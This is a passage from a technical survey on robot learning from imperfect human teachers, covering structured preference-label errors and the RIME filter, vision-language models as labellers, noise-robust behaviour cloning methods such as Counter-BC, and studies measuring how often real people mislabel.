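A reliable teacher ends up with a positive α. If a teacher answers at random, α tends towards zero and that teacher's labels lose influence. A teacher who reverses every label gets a negative α, which flips the labels back, so a consistently wrong teacher is as informative as a consistently right one. On four simulated tasks that included such teachers, the method did better than PEBBLE and RIME, which treat labels without regard to their source.

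This kind of adversary is much simpler than an attacker who answers honestly most of the time and reverses only the labels that matter. The method also depends on most teachers being reliable. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which group of teachers is right. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, Hosseini and colleagues recovered the correct sign about 99% of the time. If most teachers reverse their labels, the robot can learn to do the opposite of what the reliable teachers want.

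## Experiments with mistakes that depend on what is being compared

Most of the filters described so far were tested with teachers who reverse labels at random. A teacher who makes as many mistakes but concentrates them on certain comparisons can do much more or much less damage. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with RIME, which leaves out labels that contradict its reward model.

### A teacher whose error rate depends on the pair

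Write T⋆(A ≻ B) for the probability that a mistake-free teacher prefers clip A, and N(A, B), as before, for the probability that a slip reverses the label on this pair. The erring teacher then prefers A with probability

T(A ≻ B) = (1 − N(A, B)) · T⋆(A ≻ B) + N(A, B) · T⋆(B ≻ A)

This is the formula for uniform flips with N in place of the constant ε. The mistake-free teacher in these experiments always picks the clip with more true reward, so N is the chance that a label is wrong. The main variants differ in which pairs of clips have a high N.

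| Variant | Pairs that tend to get wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips with nearly the same recorded states and actions |
| Encoded distance | Clips that remain close after a neural network has compressed each into a short list of numbers |
| Magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in the size of the joint torques or, for robot arms, of the hand's movements |
| Margin | Pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores |
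| Distance hybrid | Pairs that rank high on an equal mix of the distance and margin criteria |
| Adversarial | Pairs on which the wrong label best fits the current reward model |

The adversarial variant is deliberate corruption, because it requires the true labels and knowledge of how RIME works. The other variants are meant to imitate the structured mistakes of people who miss small differences or find jerky movement hard to judge.

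To reach an error rate of 10%, the margin teacher mislabels the 10% of pairs with the closest scores and labels all the others correctly. A person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time, but this teacher is always wrong on these pairs. Majority voting and the Soft-TAC loss both need the right answer to be the more common one on every pair, so neither could correct these labels.

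### Results at equal error rates

Li and colleagues used the simulated robots Walker, Quadruped and HalfCheetah (a running task) and the Meta-World arm tasks Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer. They set the error rate to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and trained five policies for each combination. The table gives three comparisons of average return, with standard deviations between runs. The last column gives each difference divided by its standard error.

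| Task and error rate | Uniform flips | Structured mistakes | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 ± 270 | 326 ± 179 (distance hybrid) | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 ± 102 | 0.04 ± 0.08 (distance hybrid) | 6.8 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 ± 104 | 360 ± 166 (distance) | 2.7 |

The error rate alone therefore does not predict how much harm mistakes do. With 40% of labels wrong, HalfCheetah either learned to run moderately well or learned nothing, depending on which labels were wrong. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the Quadruped gap could easily be chance, despite its size. The Walker gap would be fairly convincing if it were the only comparison in the study, but it is one of 96 on the walking and running tasks. The results at 20% and 30% give it some support, because distance mistakes also did less harm than uniform flips at those rates.

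The patterned mistakes led to a lower average return than uniform flips in 65 of those 96 comparisons. They did worse in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate but only 11 of 24 at 20%, so there is no steady trend across error rates. The comparisons are also not independent, because all eight variants at a given task and error rate are compared with the same five uniform-flip runs. If those five runs were lucky, all eight variants would look harmful.

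### When confusing similar clips is cheap

Why would mistakes on similar clips do little damage? Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of features, R(A) = w · φ(A). Training on a label that names A as the winner then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − P(A ≻ B)) · (φ(A) − φ(B))

If the two clips are almost the same, the second factor is close to zero, so the label barely changes the weights, whether it is right or wrong. Li and colleagues add that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so a robot that ranks them in the wrong order loses little.

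*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also hints that mistakes may do less harm when they fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal reward. With the B-Pref teacher that errs this way, a standard method succeeded on Button Press 71.8% of the time. With uniform flips, success was 16.0% at a 10% error rate and 2.3% at 15%. But the tests with uniform flips used a different algorithm and longer training, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

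The explanation fits Walker better than the other tasks. Across all six tasks and four error rates, performance was worse with distance mistakes than with uniform flips in 18 of 24 cases, including every case on Quadruped, Hammer and Button Press. On Hammer with 10% errors, the average return was 1,378 with distance mistakes and 4,058 with uniform flips.

A likely reason is that two clips can be close in measured position but far apart in reward. A seated peg and a peg resting on the rim differ by a few millimetres, but only the seated peg completes the task. A teacher who always gets such pairs wrong misleads the robot at the stage where precision matters most. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that the measure of similarity matters, since Walker's return at 40% errors was 360 with plain distance and 94 with encoded distance.

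### Mistakes that pass the filter

RIME's filter is weak against margin mistakes. If the reward model scores the better clip higher by g, a wrong label has a disagreement of ln(1 + e^g). When g is 4, the disagreement is 4.0, which is above the early threshold of 3.2 from the Button Press example above, so RIME leaves the label out. When g is 0.2, the disagreement is only 0.80, so RIME trains on the wrong label.

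A half-trained model may give two clips nearly equal scores even when their true rewards are not close, because it hasn't yet learned what separates them. A correct label on that pair would be especially useful, but a wrong one can start an error that the filter later preserves. If the model comes to score the worse clip 0.2 higher, the wrong label has a disagreement of 0.60, while a correct label would have 0.80. With its late threshold of 0.71, RIME would keep the wrong label and discard the correct one.

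The HalfCheetah results fit this account. With 40% margin mistakes, RIME's return was 2, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, reached 188. With uniform flips at the same rate, RIME did better than PEBBLE, 309 to 234.

Results on Walker again differed from those on the other tasks. Margin mistakes did no more harm there than uniform flips at error rates up to 30%, and adversarial mistakes did less harm than uniform flips at every rate. On the three arm tasks, adversarial mistakes did more harm than uniform flips in all twelve comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME's ability to remove errors varies between tasks, but that does not explain why the results differ.

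Magnitude mistakes were often easier to handle than uniform flips. On Button Press with 40% errors, the return was 2,907 with magnitude mistakes and 1,238 with uniform flips. Li and colleagues suspect that RIME detects errors more easily when they share an obvious feature, such as large torques. Combining magnitude with margin removed this advantage on the walking and running tasks, but Li and colleagues tuned the mix separately for each task and error rate, which may exaggerate the effect.

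### Whether to use a filter at all

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove wrong labels: PEBBLE, SURF, which adds labels generated by its own reward model, and RUNE, which rewards exploration where its reward models disagree. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%.

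If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. RIME missed it less often than that on Walker and Quadruped and slightly more often on HalfCheetah. On the arm tasks, RIME had the highest average in 45 of 60 comparisons, including all twelve with uniform flips. Its losses there were concentrated on Hammer, where at least one unfiltered method beat it in seven of eight cases with distance or distance-hybrid mistakes. These results show that a filter can make things worse when mistakes fall where its reward model is weak, but they don't support giving up filters.

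Knowing the pattern of mistakes helps a great deal. In a test on Walker with distance mistakes, Li and colleagues discarded the most similar pairs before training. When they discarded a share equal to the true error rate, the robot did better than with RIME alone at every error rate. However, this nearly tells the algorithm which labels are wrong, because the simulated teacher errs on exactly those pairs. A cruder rule, keeping only the least similar half, doesn't require knowing the error rate and still helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong.

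### Vision-language models as teachers

Experiments with simulated mistakes can't show whether any real teacher's mistakes depend on what is being compared. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, provide one way to check because nobody programs their mistakes. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) asked such a model which of two images was closer to a stated goal and trained a reward model on the answers.

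*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on pairs of frames from the same demonstration and measured how their accuracy depends on the number of frames between the two. The models could also decline to answer.

| Frames apart | Declined to answer | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
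| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

*S-EPOA* (2024) and *CLARIFY* (2025) also found this similarity pattern in labelling tests with people, whose accuracy rose with the difference in reward.

Li and colleagues tested whether a robot can learn from a teacher whose mistakes depend on what is being compared. On Cart Pole, the smallest of three Qwen models gave wrong labels 46% of the time, but the policy learned to balance the pole. Its return was −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate (values nearer zero are better). Most of the wrong labels were for pairs of images in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle, so the reward model could still learn that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

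The larger models complicate this result, since one with 7% wrong labels led to a return of −158, while uniform flips at that rate gave −22. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so neither this reversal nor the exact ranking of the models is well supported. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal, the models mislabelled 30% to 46% of pairs and no policy succeeded. In one case the ball was already in the goal, but the model treated it as out of view.

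The similarity pattern suggests choosing pairs that are easier to tell apart. Many algorithms instead choose pairs on which their reward models disagree, and *S-EPOA* warns that this can make indistinguishable clips more common. Wu and colleagues score each pair by multiplying its expected information by the predicted chance that the teacher will answer. They tested this on a drawer-opening task with a simulated teacher fitted to the five models' behaviour. Success averaged 14% with random pairs, 21% with the most informative pairs, 70% with the pairs most likely to be answered, and 81% with the pairs that had the highest product.

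Clearer pairs won't fix every mistake. Later frames in a demonstration usually show more progress, so a model that only recognised which frame came later would do well in Wu and colleagues' accuracy test. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 automatic evaluators for this problem on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. But their step-by-step scores followed how much of an attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task, and none signalled when the decisive camera view was missing. An evaluator like this could give a high score to a peg that had been seated and then popped out, even though a seated peg looks quite different from one that has popped out.

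A teacher's mistakes can also depend on the order of the images it compares. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) found that one model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on every arm task tested. On a window-opening task, it chose the second image 94% of the time and its accuracy was 55%. Showing the images in random order makes this bias behave much like uniform flips, and asking the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, would expose it.

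Müller and Kudenko also limit what wrong labels can do. They keep a true reward for completing the task and use the labels only to learn a score Φ(s) for how promising each state looks. On a step from s to s′, the robot receives the true reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, these additions cancel over an attempt except for the first and last scores. Setting the last score to zero leaves −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and this is the same whatever the policy does. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning down but can't change which policy is best.

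In a door-opening test with labels reversed at random, the robot eventually learned even when every label was wrong, and the labels sped up learning once about 60% of them were correct. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the learned score directly to the true reward, as in *RL-VLM-F*, the score interfered with learning on three of five tasks. The safer method needs a reliable signal of success, but engineers often use preference labels because they don't have one.

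## Training methods that correct noisy demonstrated actions

An algorithm can shift a demonstrated action slightly towards the one the teacher probably meant, whereas it can only keep, drop or reverse a preference label. Counter-BC, which Sagheb and Losey introduced in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, makes these shifts using a fixed set of recordings. It doesn't require anyone to rank the demonstrations or the robot to practise. Three earlier methods left the recorded actions unchanged and adjusted how much each one counts. All three rely on most of the data being good.

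### Earlier methods that trust the majority

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, train a policy in several rounds. The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In later rounds, each recorded action counts in proportion to the probability that the previous policy gave it, so training maximises

Σᵢ π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ) · log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Suppose that in one state 60% of the recorded actions are right and the other 40% are all the same wrong action. A policy flexible enough to match its weighted data gives the right action a probability of 60% after the first round, 69% after the second and 88% after the fifth. This method is called mode-seeking cloning because it favors the most common action, or mode. It assumes that the most common action is the right one. If only 40% of the recorded actions are right, the same five rounds reduce the right action's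 probability to 12%.

Sasaki and Yamashina tested their method on four simulated walking and running robots, with random mistakes in the demonstrations. On a scale where the mistake-free teacher scores 1, their method averaged 0.75, compared with 0.20 for a single cloned policy. Some of the gain came from combining five networks, which raised ordinary cloning to 0.44. With five networks and five rounds, the method requires about 25 times as much training as a single cloned policy.

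Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, train a classifier to tell demonstrations apart from a mixture of the robot's own behaviour and demonstrations that look bad. The robot then practises until the classifier can no longer separate the two. The classifier's loss ℓ is symmetric, which means that for any score g

ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = constant

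Soft-TAC and the absolute-error loss for preference labels have this property too. With a symmetric loss, bad demonstrations only rescale the classifier's average loss:

loss on the mixed data = (α − κ(1 − λ)) · (loss when separating good from bad data) + constant

α is the share of good demonstrations, κ is the share of the robot's behaviour that already matches the good teacher's, and λ is the share of bad-looking demonstrations in the mixture. As long as the factor in front is positive, the best classifier for the mixed data is also the best for separating good from bad. If more than half the demonstrations are good, setting λ to one half keeps the factor positive for every κ.

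The demonstrations have no labels showing which are bad, so the method uses co-training, in which classifiers label data for one another. The proof assumes that all the bad data come from one inferior policy, and that the robot's behaviour is always a blend of that policy and the good one. The robot has to practise during training, so the method does not work from recordings alone.

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) considers deliberate corruption, where an attacker may change a fraction ε of the recorded state-action pairs in any way. The method splits the pairs at random into small batches, computes the average loss in each, and updates the policy on the batch with the median loss. In the full version, a second policy competes with the first, and the median is taken over the differences between their losses. Each batch holds at most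 1/(3ε) pairs, so at least two thirds of the batches contain no altered pairs and the attacker can't control the median.

That rule allows 33 pairs per batch when the attacker alters 1% of the data, three at 10% and one at 20%. The paper's definition of corruption allows any altered fraction ε below one half, but above one third the rule would limit a batch to less than one pair.

The guarantee bounds the loss in return by a constant times

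(1 / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(|Π| / δ) / N + τ )

where N is the number of recorded pairs, γ the discount factor and τ the final value of the training objective. Part of τ is proportional to ε, so more data do not remove it. The bound avoids the exponential penalty for slips in recorded demonstrations because the attacker changes the records and not the teacher's path. Every unaltered pair still comes from a state that the clean expert visits.

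On four simulated robots with 60,000 recorded pairs, the method performed nearly as well with 20% of the actions altered as ordinary cloning did with clean data. It took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's return. The experiments replaced actions at randomly chosen steps with extreme or random values, so they tested large random mistakes rather than changes a clever attacker would make.

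### How Counter-BC works

Counter-BC uses the error model from the first section, a = a⋆ + ε, in which the recorded action is the intended one plus an error. For each recorded pair, it considers every action within a radius Δ of the recorded one:

C(s, a) = { a′ : ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ Δ }

Sagheb and Losey call these counterfactual actions, because the teacher might have meant them but did not show them. Training minimises

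L(θ) = − Σ_(s,a) Σ_(a′ in C(s,a)) w(a′) · log π_θ(a′ | s)

The weight w(a′) is the policy's current probability for a′, rescaled so that the weights in each set sum to 1. If Δ is 0, the set contains only the recorded action, so its weight is 1 and the formula is ordinary behaviour cloning. Mode-seeking cloning also keeps only the recorded action but takes its weight from the previous policy.

A little algebra shows what this loss rewards. Write Z for the total probability that the policy gives to the actions in the set. The loss on one recorded pair is then

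entropy of the weights − log Z

Entropy measures how spread out the weights are, and it is 0 when a single action has all the weight. The second term is 0 when the policy never acts outside the set. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy puts all its weight on one action within Δ of the recorded one.

The algorithm samples the candidate actions once, before training begins. At each update it computes their probabilities under the current policy, rescales them into weights and adjusts the network. Training took about five times as long as behaviour cloning. For actions scaled to a maximum length of 1, Sagheb and Losey suggest a Δ of about 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for beginners. They used 0.4 in most experiments.

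### An example with one slip

Suppose the arm holds a peg above the board and can move left or right at speeds from −1 to 1, with positive speeds to the right. The teacher intends to move the peg towards the slot at a speed of 0.4 per millimetre of distance between them. In one of five demonstrated actions, the peg is already aligned with the slot, but the teacher's thumb slips and pushes the joystick to 0.3.

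| Slot relative to peg | Intended action | Recorded action | Allowed with Δ = 0.1 | Allowed with Δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm left | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 to −0.7 | −1 to −0.4 |
| 1 mm left | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.8 to 0 |
| Aligned | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 1 mm right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 2 mm right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1 |

A flexible network trained by behaviour cloning reproduces all five actions, so the arm pushes an aligned peg out of line. With Δ = 0.1, a policy that stays inside every set must still move an aligned peg at a speed of at least 0.2. With Δ = 0.4, the intended rule lies inside all five sets and has zero loss.

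The aligned peg shows how the two terms of the loss work. A policy that chooses 0 and 0.3 equally often has a loss of 0.69 because it is undecided, even though both actions are in the set. A policy that chooses 0 on 90% of attempts and −0.5 on the rest has a loss of 0.11 because −0.5 is outside the set.

However, a policy that copies the slip exactly also has a loss of 0, as does one that moves at half the intended speed. Because the loss does not favour the intended rule over either of them, Sagheb and Losey rely on the network's bias towards simple policies. They assume that the network's output changes little when its input changes little, so training should settle on similar actions in neighbouring states.

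### Simplicity against fidelity

Increasing Δ enlarges every set, so any policy that fitted before still fits, and simpler ones may fit too. The simplest policy that fits is therefore never more complex than before, but it may deviate further from the recorded actions.

In the example, a straight line first fits at Δ = 0.15, but that line is the intended rule with 0.15 added to every action. The intended rule fits once Δ reaches 0.3, the size of the slip. At Δ = 0.8, a policy that never moves the arm also fits.

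Sagheb and Losey describe this trade-off as proved, but their argument covers only the two extremes. At Δ = 0 the method is behaviour cloning. With an unlimited Δ, any policy that always does the same thing in the same state minimises the loss, whatever the teacher showed. Between those extremes they rely on experiments, in which performance with human demonstrations rose with Δ and then fell. They warn that a Δ much larger than the teacher's errors can give worse results than behaviour cloning. No automatic way of choosing Δ exists yet, and one cannot tell from the recorded data alone how large the errors are.

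### Tests with simulated and human teachers

Twenty students taught three simulated tasks: crossing a road junction, balancing a pole on a cart and steering a racing car from images. Synthetic teachers demonstrated the same tasks with Gaussian or uniform errors added to the best action. A fourth task came from Robomimic, a standard dataset in which six other people of varying skill used a robot arm to put a can in a bin.

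Sagheb and Losey compared Counter-BC with four alternatives: ordinary cloning, mode-seeking cloning, a network with a memory of recent states, and a weighted version of cloning that estimates how reliable the demonstrations are in each state. The table gives Counter-BC's relative improvement over each.

| Compared with | Junction | Pole balancing | Car racing | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
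| Weighted cloning | 144% | 129% | 1,179% | 13% |
| Cloning with memory | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |
| Mode-seeking cloning | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |

The racing percentages are probably so large because they were calculated by dividing by the other policies' very low scores. The gains of 11% to 21% on the can task are a better guide to what an engineer might expect, because people gave the demonstrations and the score was the share of successful attempts. The weighted version was also at a disadvantage, because the method it simplifies was designed for data that record which teacher gave each demonstration, and these data lacked that information.

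Counter-BC outperformed the alternatives with both Gaussian and uniform errors. Its lead generally grew as Sagheb and Losey increased the uniform errors from zero to the size of the largest possible action, although every method performed close to chance on the racing task when the errors were largest.

Mode-seeking cloning sometimes outperformed Counter-BC when the synthetic teacher was usually exactly right and occasionally made a random error. Sagheb and Losey point out that the most common action is then the correct one. The peg example suggests another reason. If the thumb had pushed the joystick to 0.9, the set with Δ = 0.4 would run from 0.5 to 1 and exclude the intended action. The loss would pull the policy towards the slip, so Counter-BC is better suited to many small errors than to a few large ones.

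The Gaussian and uniform errors averaged zero, so behaviour cloning could largely overcome them with enough data. The tests with increasing noise used only 400 recorded steps, less than a fifth of a typical lap on the racing task. They show that Counter-BC learns more from a small, noisy dataset, but not how much of that advantage would remain with a large one.

The same 20 people then taught a real robot arm to play air hockey. Each steered it with a joystick for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and trained every method except the network with memory on random samples of 200 to 3,200 steps, with ten runs at each of five sample sizes.

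Over these 50 runs, the arm hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with any of the three alternatives (p < 0.001 for each). It also took less time per hit. The distance it travelled per hit was shorter than with ordinary or mode-seeking cloning but no different from the weighted version. With that version, the arm mostly stayed near its starting position and often missed.

This is good evidence that the method can cope with real human errors on a physical robot. The significance tests rule out luck in sampling and training, but they don't show how well the result would carry over to other teachers, because all 50 runs used demonstrations from the same 20 people. The largest sample also contained only about 7% of the roughly 48,000 recorded steps. It would be useful to test whether behaviour cloning catches up when it trains on all of them.

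### When the intended policy isn't the simpler one

Counter-BC assumes that mistakes make the data more complicated than the teacher's intended policy. A mistake that most teachers share may not complicate the data. If all five recorded speeds in the peg example were 0.2 above the intended ones, they would still lie on a straight line. A network that fit this line would have a loss of 0, so training would not move it away. The intended rule would also have a loss of 0 at Δ = 0.4, but the data would give no basis for choosing it.

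Sasaki and Yamashina found a similar weakness in mode-seeking cloning, which did worse when the mistaken action was always the same than when it varied. Sriraman and colleagues' guarantee for NAILGUN also weakens when mistakes concentrate on one action.

Counter-BC can also fail when teachers use two different good strategies. Suppose some teachers steer left around an obstacle, at −0.4, and others steer right, at 0.4. Sagheb and Losey expect Counter-BC to settle on one side, which would be harmless if both work. But with Δ = 0.4, the only action inside both sets is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle and has the lowest possible loss. The policies in their experiments had a single peak, so they could not represent both strategies. If teachers have different goals, Sagheb and Losey suggest first separating the demonstrations by intent, which requires knowing or inferring what each teacher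 wanted.

A rare action can also be the right one. Closing the gripper may take up only 1% of the steps in a demonstration but still determine whether the task succeeds. If the median method uses batches of three, at most 3% of the batches would contain such a step, so the median loss would hardly change if the policy never learned to grasp.

Counter-BC protects large, rare actions better because the policy has to stay within Δ of the recorded action in every state, even rare ones. It can still smooth away small actions. It cannot distinguish a deliberate sideways nudge of 0.3 that frees a jammed peg from the slip in the example, unless other recordings show the same nudge in similar states.

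### Rebuilding actions from cleaner examples

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, account for rare actions when deciding what to correct. Their method, DMDR, first compresses the recorded states and actions with neural networks, then compares how isolated each sample is with how isolated its neighbours are. A few similar grasping actions can pass this test even though they are far from most of the data.

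DMDR treats the less isolated half of the states, and likewise of the actions, as clean. It adds noise to the state-action pairs in which both parts count as clean and trains diffusion models to remove it. When only one part of a pair looks wrong, DMDR rebuilds it from the other, using one model for actions and another for states. It discards pairs in which both parts look wrong. Another network estimates how noisy each doubtful sample is, so that DMDR can leave nearly clean ones unchanged.

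In a simulated task of picking up an object, Chen and colleagues added random noise to 20% of the states and 20% of the actions. DMDR succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 44% for behaviour cloning and 53% for mode-seeking cloning with five networks. The gains were smaller elsewhere. When a robot hand had to rotate a block, with noise in 40% of the states and actions, DMDR succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 46% for behaviour cloning and 55% for mode-seeking cloning.

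DMDR's success depends heavily on the share of samples it treats as reliable. On the picking task, it succeeded 54% of the time when that share was 90%, 91% when it was 50%, and 33% when it was 40%. About 80% of the states and actions were clean, so these results show the effect of a poor cut-off but don't show what happens when most of the data are wrong. The independent noise in states and actions also resembles faulty sensors more than a teacher who misjudges the task.

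### Whether simpler policies are better at all

Evidence from late 2026 casts doubt on simplicity as a general guide. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated teachers that move smoothly, vary their strategies as people do, and occasionally make mistakes and recover. On two of the tasks, policies kept improving long after their loss on held-out demonstrations had begun to rise, although a rising loss usually indicates that a network is memorising its training data. On basic tasks where policies received exact position measurements instead of images, performance also kept improving as networks grew to about 500 million parameters.

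Park and Levine suggest that a policy that follows individual demonstrations closely may drift less, but they have not established this. Their experiments did not isolate the effect of the mistakes, so they don't show that copying them helps. They do show that good behaviour can itself be complicated, and that smoothing it could remove something useful. Sagheb and Losey's main policies were much smaller networks that chose one action at a time, whereas many current systems plan a sequence of actions. They say that their loss can be added to diffusion policies, but they did not test this.

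A confident policy can also be harder to improve through later practice. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that a cloned policy may give no probability to a good action missing from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning that relies on the policy's own attempts then never discovers that action. Counter-BC can choose actions that nobody demonstrated, but it also pushes the policy towards a single choice in each state.

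*EgoForesight* (2026) handles unreliable actions without requiring the intended policy to be simple. It combines robot demonstrations with first-person recordings of people, which have less reliable action labels. Training adds random noise to the recorded actions, and the networks learn to predict how to remove it. The method adds more noise to actions from less trusted sources but keeps images of what happens next comparatively clear. The networks therefore depend less on the exact recorded movement and more on the scene and its outcome. The engineer doesn't need to know the error rate but must judge which sources to trust more.

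## How often and in what ways real people err when teaching robots

How much a filter or a corrected loss helps depends on how often teachers err and on which signals, and few studies have measured this in real people. Published error rates for preference labels range from 40% to 60%, but these are the shares of labels that contradict a reward function written by an engineer. The teacher may have meant every label that was counted as wrong.

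### Labels that contradict a designed reward

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, their label filter, with five students who had no background in robotics. The researchers told the students only to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. Training used 100 labels, collected ten at a time. Each student also labelled clips for PEBBLE, the unfiltered baseline. The clips from both methods came in shuffled order, so the students couldn't favour either one.

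Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a backflip reward that Christiano and colleagues wrote by hand. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than PEBBLE.

If the students' errors were uniform random flips, this result would be very surprising, because at a rate of 40% the 100 labels would be only about as useful as four clean ones. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations with 40% of labels flipped, RIME failed on the running task Cheetah even with 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that many of the students' "errors" were either sensible judgements that didn't match the reward or slips on pairs that hardly mattered.

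The disagreement is even larger on the Adroit pen task, in which a simulated hand twirls a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compared human labels with the task's true reward on two sets of recordings. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time on one set and 55% on the other, more than the 50% expected from random labels.

The paper's method nevertheless scored 70 and 89 with these labels, probably on the benchmark's usual scale, where an expert scores 100. LiRE, a rival method, scored 4.5 and 14.4 with human labels on the same two sets. The higher scores don't show that the labels were good, because the paper's method also used behaviour cloning on this task, and its policies may have learned more from the recordings than from the preferences.

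### What a disagreement rate can contain

Suppose that a teacher's honest judgement differs from the designed reward on a share d of pairs, and that random slips reverse a share q of the labels. The share of labels that contradict the reward is then

d(1 − q) + q(1 − d)

Exchanging d and q leaves the formula unchanged, so the disagreement rate alone can't separate honest differences from slips. The students' 40% disagreement rate could come from slips in 40% of their labels, or from slips in 5% and honest disagreement with the reward on 39% of pairs. A filter would help in the first case, but in the second it might discard labels that reflect what the teacher wants.

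The pen labels are easier to interpret. Slips that affect fewer than half the labels pull the disagreement rate towards 50%, so slips alone can't explain a rate of 60%. If 10% of those labels were slips, the underlying judgements must have contradicted the reward on 62.5% of pairs. This argument needs a reasonable number of labels, since 60% is two standard errors from chance with 100 labels but more than four with 500. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* calls the labels exceptionally noisy, but random noise doesn't explain why most of them contradict the reward. The labellers may have misread the pen's movement in the same way, or valued something that the reward omits. The reward may also be a poor guide to short clips.

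Cao and colleagues describe a difference in taste. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with each clip's total reward shown on screen to help with close calls. In some pairs the clip with the higher reward looked clumsy or indirect, and most volunteers chose the other one. They could see the rewards, so they hadn't simply misjudged them. The reward depends only on how close the hand is to the handle and how far the window has opened, so it can't penalise awkward movement as such. Cao and colleagues don't say how common such pairs were, and the clumsiness explanation is their own.

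Sometimes a person's label is correct even though it disagrees with the reward. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which also supplied the labels for the pen task, compared people with a scripted teacher that adds up the reward in each clip. In one pair from a maze task, the person considered the direction the robot was heading and gave the correct label, while the script gave the wrong one. In the peg task, if the only reward is for seating the peg, a clip of the arm approaching the slot and a clip of it backing away both total 0, so the script can't tell which is better, although a person sees it at once.

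### Comparing people with experts, with each other and with themselves

Researchers can judge labels against a standard other than the designed reward. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) had experts label 300 clips of a simulated driving task and measured crowd workers' accuracy against those labels. Its organisers also checked labels during the work and rewrote the instructions to address common problems. Experts can recognise good driving that a reward function misses, but a crowd worker who simply prefers a gentler style still counts as wrong.

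*AlignDiff* (2023) asked three annotators to compare the same 100 pairs of videos. It counted agreement only when all three gave the same answer, and left out pairs they judged equivalent. Agreement was high for concrete attributes of a robot's movement and lower for how human the movement looked. Requiring unanimity is a strict test, because three people who are each independently right 90% of the time would all agree on only 73% of pairs.

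Differences between annotators also make a reward model harder to fit. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models on crowd-sourced labels with five methods, and none predicted held-out labels well. They plausibly attribute this to people having different preferences, but mistakes would also make the labels harder to predict, and a poor fit doesn't show which was the cause.

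A more direct test is whether people agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested this with people who rated language models' answers. It compared each person's scores on pairs of similar prompts and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in one dataset and about a third in another. Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts weren't identical.

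A researcher could show a robot's teacher the same pair of clips twice, then show them any conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. This would come much closer to measuring mistakes, but none of the studies of robot teachers described here did it.

### Ratings that depend on what the robot did before

A teacher can also give opposite ratings to the same action without making a mistake. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

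The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round it took the same passable route for every group, which was safe but slow. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed forbidden squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
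| Passable (safe but slow) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (safe and fast) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

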